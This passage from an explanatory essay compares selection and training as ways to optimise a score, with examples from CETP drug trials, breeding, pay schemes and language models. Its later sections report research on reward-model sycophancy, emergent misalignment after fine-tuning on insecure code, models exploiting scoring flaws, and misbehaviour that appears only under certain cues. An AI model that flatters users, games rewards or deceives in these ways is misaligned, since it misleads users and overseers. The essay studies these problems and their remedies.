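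It is less clear that the higher pressure killed people. Armitage and colleagues think it probably outweighed any benefit from the changes in cholesterol. But ACC reports that 0.9% of the patients whose pressure rose by more than 2.5 mmHg died, compared with 1.5% of the others. This doesn't rule out blood pressure as a cause, because the patients who were already most ill may have been the least likely to show a rise. Deaths were more common among patients with larger changes in potassium or bicarbonate, which suggests that the second path harmed patients through something other than blood pressure.

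In a later analysis, *Relationship between atorvastatin dose and the harm caused by torcetrapib*, Barter, Rye and colleagues (2012) found the harm only among patients taking the lowest dose of the statin, 10 mg. The trial had not randomised the statin dose. Doctors had adjusted it to bring each patient's LDL down to a target, so patients on different doses may have differed in other ways. Barter, Caulfield and colleagues described the mechanism as unknown and said they could not exclude harm from blocking CETP itself.

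### Other drugs with the same target

If blocking CETP raised blood pressure, the drugs that raise HDL most should also raise blood pressure most. Armitage and colleagues compare the four drugs that reached large outcome trials. In the last column, a figure above 1 means more cardiovascular events than in the control group.

| Drug | Patients | Change in HDL | Change in systolic pressure (mmHg) | Relative rate of events (95% interval) |
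|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalcetrapib | 15,871 | +27% | +0.6 | 1.04 (0.93–1.16) |
| Torcetrapib | 15,067 | +70% | +5.4 | 1.25 (1.09–1.44) |
| Anacetrapib | 30,449 | +104% | +0.7 | 0.91 (0.85–0.97) |
| Evacetrapib | 12,092 | +132% | +1.2 | 1.01 (0.92–1.11) |

Anacetrapib and evacetrapib raised HDL much more than torcetrapib did, with a fraction of its effect on blood pressure. So most of torcetrapib's effect on blood pressure comes from the molecule itself, not from its action on the target. The genetic prediction of a slight fall in blood pressure isn't quite right for the other two drugs either. When Schmidt and colleagues pooled the trials, they found small, statistically significant rises for both.

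The table also casts doubt on raising HDL as a goal. Evacetrapib more than doubled HDL but made no difference to cardiovascular events. Anacetrapib reduced them by 9%, but Armitage and colleagues can explain the whole reduction by its effect on LDL and related particles. Nurmohamed, Ditmarsch and Kastelein (2021), in *Cholesteryl ester transfer protein inhibitors*, point out that variants in other genes that change only HDL are not associated with cardiovascular disease. If so, this is an example of causal Goodhart, since HDL tracked heart health only as long as nobody intervened to change it. However, when Schmidt and colleagues modelled HDL and LDL together, the protective effect of low CETP seemed to act through HDL.

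The answer to this question affects how much harm torcetrapib's side effects must have done to explain the drug's failure. *High-Density Lipoprotein*, a sceptical article from 2014, argues that they can't explain it. By its reckoning, higher HDL should have prevented 75% of deaths and lower LDL another 25%, so the side effects would have had to cancel both benefits and then do further harm. But most of that predicted benefit depends on the assumption that raising HDL saves lives, and if it doesn't, the side effects had much less benefit to cancel.

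Developers have since changed their objective and sell a newer CETP blocker, obicetrapib, for lowering LDL. It also raises HDL by up to 165%, according to the review *Achieving More Optimal Lipid Control with Non-Statin Lipid Lowering Therapy*. The European Commission approved the drug in September 2026, its first approval anywhere according to NewAmsterdam Pharma (2026). The British regulator approved it in November (MHRA, *Obicetrapib approved to lower LDL-cholesterol in adults with primary hypercholesterolaemia*, 2026). A trial of its effect on cardiovascular events is still running.

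Genetic data can warn of harm that a drug causes by acting on its target. Schmidt and colleagues found that each reduction of one microgram per millilitre in CETP raises the odds of age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease, by 31%. Any drug that blocks CETP might therefore carry this risk, even if it has no other harmful effects. Gene variants could not have predicted that one such drug, anacetrapib, would build up in body fat, because blocking CETP does not cause the build-up. Researchers could still detect the drug in some patients' blood two to four years after the last dose.

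### Tracing the drug's other effects

Brody and colleagues tried to use genetics to find the paths that studies of CETP had missed. They started from everything the drug had been seen to change, rather than from its target.

An earlier team had measured 1,129 proteins in the blood of some of the trial's patients, before treatment and three months into it. Torcetrapib changed the levels of 200 of them. Brody and colleagues removed the proteins that cholesterol and other blood fats affect, because changes in those might reflect the drug's intended action. For 95 of the remaining proteins, they found gene variants that raise or lower the protein's level in the general population. They then used Mendelian randomisation to estimate how each of these proteins affects 19 health outcomes.

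Natural variation is more useful here than it was for CETP alone. Researchers can use the trial to find which proteins the molecule changes, then use genetic variation to find what changing each protein does. Combining the two can cover a causal path that neither reveals alone.

The results are promising but weaker than they first look. Six proteins affected blood pressure. For four of them, the change during treatment predicted higher pressure, as the trial had found, but for the other two it predicted lower pressure. By chance alone, at least four of the six would match the trial about a third of the time. One of the four, PDE5A, is also puzzling, because the genetic data suggest that having less of it raises blood pressure, yet drugs that block it, such as sildenafil, lower blood pressure.

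Brody and colleagues also ran the analysis in reverse and found that 73% of the proteins left after the first step respond to the health outcomes or the processes behind them, so a changed protein may be a consequence of the harm rather than its cause. The researchers also already knew the trial's result. A better test would be to predict the side effects of a drug whose large trial has not yet reported results. Newer methods measure about 11,000 proteins, but a blood test could still miss damage confined to another tissue.

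### What the comparison can't settle

Studying people with low CETP involves both intervention and selection, because their gene variants are themselves causes, set at conception, and the researcher only picks these people out afterwards. Selecting people for high HDL, whatever its cause, would give a different mixture, including some with low CETP, some who exercise a lot and some with other variants. The comparison with torcetrapib is therefore mostly between two ways of acting on the same protein. It is still relevant to the main question because it shows that the effect on Y depends on how U went up as well as on how far.

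Common variants also affect CETP less than the drug does. If blood pressure starts to rise only once a drug has blocked most of a person's CETP, studies of common variants would never detect the rise. Sofat and colleagues found no such threshold in the drug's effects on blood fats, but they had no usable figures for how blood pressure depends on the dose.

Rare mutations have an effect on HDL closer in size to the drug's. Armitage and colleagues describe a study of 58,469 people, 60 of whom carried a mutation that disables one copy of the gene. The carriers' HDL was 0.59 mmol/L higher, about three quarters of the effect of torcetrapib. But systolic pressure varies between people with a standard deviation of around 20 mmHg. The average of 60 carriers would therefore have a standard error of about 2.6 mmHg, so even a rise as large as torcetrapib's could go undetected.

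Timing may also matter. A person with low CETP has had it since before birth, and the developing body may have compensated. The body of a patient who starts a drug at 60 has had no chance to do this during development. Sofat and colleagues saw no sign of compensation in blood fats, where the genes and the drug had similar effects, but compensation could still occur in blood pressure. For reasons like these, Schmidt and colleagues trust Mendelian randomisation more for the direction of a drug's effect than for its size.

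A trial reported in November 2026 gives reason for caution about using natural variation to predict even the direction of an intervention's effect. Genetic evidence had long suggested that lipoprotein(a), another cholesterol-carrying particle, causes cardiovascular disease, as Campbell (2026) notes in *Lp(a)HORIZON, Oral PCSK9s, and 2027 Lipid Trials, with Kausik Ray*. In the trial of 8,323 patients, the drug pelacarsen lowered lipoprotein(a) by an average of 78%. According to the American Heart Association's *Lp(a) HORIZON trial* (2026), this made no difference to the time before a major cardiovascular event. Lifelong lower lipoprotein(a) may protect arteries in a way that a few years of treatment can't, or the drug may have some offsetting effect. The main result can't distinguish between these explanations.

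The genetic evidence did not reveal the harm that torcetrapib caused, and it suggested a benefit from pelacarsen that the drug did not provide.

### Breeding, embryo screening and gene editing

Selection has side effects when traits share genes or resources. Rauw, Kanis and colleagues (1998), in *Undesirable side effects of selection for high production efficiency in farm animals*, reviewed more than 100 publications on broiler chickens, pigs and dairy cattle selected for high production. The animals had metabolic, reproductive and health problems. Rauw and colleagues suggested that this was because an animal that puts more of its resources into growth or milk has less left for everything else. By the formula for correlated responses, only traits with no genetic correlation with yield would have kept the same average.

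Parents may one day be able to choose between selection and intervention. Some clinics already score IVF embryos for genetic risks so that parents can select among them. Gene editing would instead change an embryo.

Embryo selection can use a variant that is only correlated with a trait, but editing needs one that causes it. For example, Sofat and colleagues used a variant called Taq1B as their main marker of low CETP, although they think it probably has no effect itself. People who have it usually also have nearby variants that do affect CETP. Parents who picked an embryo with two copies of Taq1B could therefore expect a child with slightly higher HDL, but an editor who inserted Taq1B alone would probably change nothing.

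The limits on selection also apply to embryos. If parents choose the highest-scoring of five embryos, no outcome can become more than five times as likely as in a random embryo of theirs, whatever the genes do. The average shift in other traits will usually be far smaller than this limit allows. For example, if the score has a linear relation with another trait among a couple's embryos, with a correlation of −0.1, the highest-scoring of five will average 0.12 standard deviations lower in that trait than the couple's average embryo. The fivefold limit doesn't apply to editing, because editing can create combinations of variants that no child of that couple could inherit.

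Editing embryos could achieve much more than selecting among them. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, estimated that the embryo with the top score for height would be only about 2.5 cm taller as an adult than the average embryo, and the one with the top score for IQ only about 2.5 points higher. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable polygenic editing*, calculated that changing a fairly small number of variants could in theory greatly reduce a person's risk of heart disease, diabetes, schizophrenia and other conditions. In a reply, Carmi, Greely and Mitchell (2025) called editing embryos against disease "unsafe and unproven".

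Harm to other traits is one reason to hesitate. Lowering the protein PCSK9 reduces LDL, and Schmidt and colleagues found that people with genetically lower levels have less coronary heart disease, with an odds ratio of 0.69. But the same analysis tentatively suggests higher odds of asthma (1.97) and Alzheimer's disease (2.43). If those two associations are right, an edit meant only to protect the heart would also affect the lungs and brain, however precisely it hit its target.

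### Paying for speed and choosing fast workers

Employers who want more output can also change what workers do or change which workers they employ. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) tried the first approach in Chinese factories. They offered workers a bonus for quantity but not quality, and collected more than 2,200 observations on 126 workers.

The effect depended on how the factory already paid its workers. Among those on a flat wage, the bonus raised output a lot and quality fell sharply. Those already on piece rates increased their output only slightly, and the quality of their work didn't change. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which rewarding one task draws effort away from another. Workers on piece rates already had a reason to favour speed, so they probably had little effort left to shift away from quality.

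We can't tell from the fall in quality what would have happened if the factories had instead kept only their fastest workers. As with the first buyer's birds, that depends on whether the fast workers were already making a larger share of faulty pieces than the slow ones.

A pay scheme often changes both how people work and who wants the job. In *Performance Pay and Productivity*, Lazear (2000) studied an American company that replaced hourly wages with piece rates for fitting car windscreens. Output per worker rose by 44%. About half of the increase came from the same people working faster, and much of the rest came from the new pay attracting and keeping more productive fitters. The company also made fitters redo faulty work in their own time, so they could not earn more by rushing and doing poor work.

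## Language models: picking the best answer or training on the score

A language model's answers can score higher if users draw several and keep the best one, or if developers change the model itself. Both methods often use the same reward model, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. The score is U, and Y can be any feature the score leaves out, such as an answer's length, its tone, or what the model writes about a different subject.

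### One score, two procedures

In best-of-n sampling, the model independently writes n answers to a user's prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the user gets the highest-scoring answer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) stresses that this doesn't modify the underlying model.

So best-of-n is selection in the strict sense, and its option pool is everything the model might write in reply to that prompt. The selection weights are the same as for the best of n plots of land. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves the matching covariance formula for any bounded feature of the answer. The selection theorem therefore applies, and best-of-n doesn't change the average of any feature that is mean-independent of the score. It also doesn't change answers to other prompts.

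In reinforcement learning, the language model answers a batch of prompts and the reward model scores the answers. An algorithm then adjusts the language model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine what it writes, to make high-scoring answers more probable. This repeats many times with new answers, often with a KL penalty for moving too far from the original model.

In theory, this too can amount to selection. If training could set the probability of every answer separately, the ideal result under a KL penalty would be

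new probability = old probability × e^(βr) / Z,

where r is the score, β is the strength of the optimisation, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The factor e^(βr)/Z is a selection weight that depends only on the score, so the selection theorem applies to it.

A real model can't set each probability separately, because the same parameters serve every prompt. Suppose a model jokes in 20% of its recipes and 20% of its answers about wills, and the score favours funny recipes. One parameter affects jokes in recipes, another affects jokes in answers about wills, and a third affects both equally. Training on recipes raises the recipe parameter and the shared one by the same amount. When 80% of recipes contain a joke, the odds of a joke have risen 16-fold, from 1:4 to 4:1, with each of these two parameters contributing a factor of four. The shared parameter therefore also raises the odds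 of a joke in an answer about wills fourfold, so half of those answers now contain one. Picking the funniest of seven recipes from the original model would give a joke 79% of the time and leave the answers about wills at 20%.

The model writes its recipes and its answers about wills separately, so they are statistically independent, and no sample of them would reveal that they depend on a shared parameter. Training on one can change the other through that parameter. Freezing the parameter would prevent this.

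### Matched scores and matched KL divergence

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, an early comparison of the two methods, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges, so they could easily measure the "true" score of any answer. The large model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from most of these comparisons. The researchers then optimised a language model against the smaller, less accurate reward models.

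Under both methods the true score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: true score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: true score = d × (a − b × ln d).

The constants a and b differ between the methods. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the best n were 100, losing the whole gain would take about five million answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it with n up to 60,000.

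Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model, measured by KL divergence, than picking the best answer did for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues point out that some changes to a model increase the KL divergence without affecting either the smaller reward model's score or the true score, and they advise against using it to compare methods. The two methods looked much more alike when compared at the same score from the smaller reward model. Reinforcement learning at first gained less true score, but it later reached a higher peak.

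So training did about as well as selection on the true score, the only outcome this experiment measured. But the smaller reward models had learned to track the true score, so the comparison doesn't show how the two methods affect features unrelated to the score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add the amount of data behind the reward model. In their model of the problem, the true scores of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The reward model learns from M comparisons, and a share p of all possible answers is relevant to any given prompt. With a KL budget of K, the gain in true score is at most

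σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The first limit is the KL bound for a bell curve. The second holds because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, about 2pM of them relevant, and the data contain no information about the rest. Even perfect use of the data therefore can't beat picking the best of those relevant answers. If every answer is relevant, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises this limit only from 3.9σ to 5.4σ. A KL budget much larger than ln(pM) risks optimising the reward model's errors.

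In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this form fitted both best-of-n and a direct reweighting of the original model's answers. Aouad and colleagues liken both methods to using noisy comparisons to choose among random draws from a bell curve. However, reweighting a fixed model's answers is also selection, so the result doesn't cover the effects of shared parameters.

A large n can make answers worse even when the model is left unchanged. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which this must eventually happen as selection on an imperfect score gets stronger. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) studies a version that favours higher-scoring answers without always taking the top one, and finds that this reduces the damage, especially when the score is poor. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality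 of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes another version that avoids answers the original model would rarely give, and its performance never falls as n grows.

### Length

Length is a good test of an unscored feature because it is easy to measure and readers notice it at once. In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) compared best-of-8 with two training methods, DPO and IPO. Both train a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without reinforcement learning or a separate reward model. The researchers tested dialogue and summarising, and judged each method by how often its answers beat the original model's.

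In theory, best-of-n has a win rate of n/(n + 1), or 89% for the best of eight. Best-of-8 achieved a high win rate and hardly changed the average response length. DPO and IPO nearly doubled the average length when they reached comparable win rates. Estimates of the KL divergence did not reflect this increase, so limiting the estimated divergence might not have prevented it.

Answer length depended more on the training method than on training itself. Gui and colleagues also trained a model to imitate best-of-8, using the best and worst of eight answers to each prompt, and its answers stayed close to the original length. An earlier attempt used only the ratio between the probabilities of the best and worst answers. Training can improve that ratio by making both answers less probable, as long as the worst answer's probability falls by a larger factor. The lost probability has to go to other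 answers, and it tended to go to very long ones, even though the objective did not reward length. Adding a term that keeps the best answers probable largely fixed the problem.

Explicitly controlling the length of answers protects their length but not their other qualities. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that a length correction did not stop training with these algorithms from eventually making answers worse, and may have aggravated the problem.

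### Agreeing with the user's mistakes

In this research, sycophancy means agreeing with a user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favour it. They took factual questions, added a hint that the user believed a wrong answer, and collected 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. For 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

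As n grew in best-of-n sampling, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others, as the covariance formula predicts. The model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning than before it. The two methods' effects shared a direction, but the tests weren't matched for score, so they don't show which method has the larger effect.

The average score is a reliable guide to the effect of optimisation only when optimisation is weak. Suppose 20% of the possible answers to a prompt agree with the user's mistake. One in a hundred of these is charming enough to outscore every answer that corrects the mistake, and the rest score just below the corrections. The highest-scoring answer agrees with the mistake 2% of the time in a sample of 10, 18% in a sample of 100 and 86% in a sample of 1,000, because larger samples are more likely to contain a charming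 answer.

To keep sycophancy from rising, Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the score of every agreeing answer. They prove that

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀)

changes the ideal result of training as little as possible, where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) over agreeing and correcting answers. (If the formula gives a negative number, no penalty is needed.) For example, suppose both kinds of answer have the same average score and follow bell curves, with a standard deviation of 1 for agreeing answers and 0.5 for correcting ones. At β = 2, training without a penalty would raise sycophancy from 20% to 53%, because more of the extreme scores belong to agreeing answers. A penalty of 0.75 would keep it at 20%.

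The penalty works only with accurate figures, as did the hen breeder's index that kept egg weight constant. A program has to detect agreement during training, and the model may learn to agree in ways the program misses.

### Narrow training with broad effects

The clearest evidence that training can change behaviour on unrelated prompts comes from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a narrower task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including praise for violence and the eradication of humanity. They called this emergent misalignment.

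*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that a copy trained on secure code did not show the misalignment. It also reports that the rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. The rate was 20% on eight questions that the original researchers had picked for their interesting results, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and found that it was largest on a test of deception, where misalignment rose by 23 percentage points. One prompt they gave other models was an unfinished sentence about what the writer would do after a betrayal. A model completed it with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun when trained on insecure code instead.

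Someone who wanted insecure code could instead draw 100 programs from the original model and keep the one with the most flaws. The code might be just as insecure, but the model would still complete the sentence about betrayal as it did before.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, tested eight models and 13 sets of harmful training data with stricter controls. For 12 of the sets, they trained a second copy of each model on the same prompts with good answers. They left out test questions about the training data's subject and measured whether a model had simply become less capable. The control models showed almost no emergent misalignment, so the bad answers caused it, rather than fine-tuning in general or the test questions.

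They also measured eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which kinds had increased. A single score for "other behaviour" can therefore hide a large change in the Y that somebody cares about.

These models learned from bad examples, but optimising a score can have a similar effect. Domingues and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic. In that study, models learned to exploit flaws in the scoring during reinforcement learning like that used in production, and emergent misalignment followed. Other researchers found emergent misalignment after training models to cheat on harmless tasks, though the effect was weak or absent in two smaller models.

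Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the original model already contains something like a villainous character, learned from human writing, and that narrow training strengthens it. The character would then be a large-scale example of a shared parameter. A second explanation is that the model infers an intention from its training data, and a third is that the training process itself is responsible. Domingues and colleagues say that nobody can yet test these explanations against one another, because each is based on different models and data.

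Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards.

### When training leaves other behaviour alone

Training on insecure code often does not cause emergent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on it, twice each. Two models, both very large, became misaligned in both runs, three in only one run, and the other seven in neither.

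The training data matter too. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model was among those affected in only one run. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that a later version of the same size gave no misaligned answers before training on risky financial data, but 40.7% of its answers were misaligned afterwards. So if a model stays aligned after training on one narrow task, that is only weak evidence that it will stay aligned after training on another.

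Reinforcement learning may disturb a model less than training on examples does. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared models that had learned a new task equally well and found that those trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities than those trained on examples. They attribute this to a smaller KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task. Reinforcement learning makes some of the answers the model already gives more common, much as selection does. Training on other people's answers can pull a model towards text it would hardly ever have written.

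*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) used both methods to train one small model to answer science questions. The KL divergence of the outputs did not fully predict how much the model forgot. Reinforcement learning preserved more of the internal circuits behind the model's earlier abilities, but was slower to teach it the new task. These experiments measured lost abilities, but a model can keep its abilities while becoming more willing to deceive.

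If reinforcement learning only made existing answers more common, enough samples from the original model would match the trained model. Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, tested this with a model that draws pictures. When prompts didn't specify where objects should go, a person found a correct picture among three from the original model about as often as a single picture from the trained model was correct. When prompts did specify positions, eight pictures from the original model included a correct one only 52% of the time, while a single picture from the trained model was correct 92% of the time.

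The trained model also solved 20 prompts that the original missed in 128 attempts, though the original solved half of these when given 1,024 attempts. Bhatnagar concludes that training mostly turns rare successes into frequent ones, but that for some prompts sampling can't realistically replace training. The experiment compared success rates, and models with equal success rates can still differ in features that the score doesn't measure. Earlier studies cited in the paper found that reinforcement learning makes a model's pictures less varied.

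Optimising an imperfect score often does no harm in much simpler settings too. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) ran tens of thousands of small simulations, such as a program moving around a grid. The true reward fell after some point as the program optimised the wrong reward harder in only 19.3% of them.

### Preventing the spread

Stopping early is the simplest remedy. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout training and found that the models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In one run, a model had acquired 93% of the skill by step 8 of 40, when its other answers were still like those of the secure-code control. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping before misalignment appeared kept at least 90% of the skill.

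A copy counted as safe if its answers weren't significantly worse than the control's, so the test could have missed a small change. Zhang and colleagues also tried several training schedules and found no well-trained model that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss, the error that training reduces. Both results could be right, because a model may write insecure code reliably before its loss stops falling. But a developer who keeps training to reduce the loss would lose the protection.

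Another method, inoculation prompting, adds to the training data an instruction asking for the bad behaviour, so that the model learns to link the behaviour to the instruction. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment in which this cut misalignment from about 20% to 3%, although suitable prompts could still bring it back. Changing the data a model is trained on before fine-tuning has been less successful. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a study that tried four mixtures of this earlier data, and emergent misalignment appeared with all four.

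*Conditional misalignment* (2026) finds that after common remedies, a model can behave well on standard tests but still behave badly when a prompt contains certain cues, some of them harmless in themselves. A developer who tests only ordinary prompts could then find the same average Y as before training, just as a visitor to the sprayed farms would count the usual 20 pairs of birds while the warden's nest boxes lasted.
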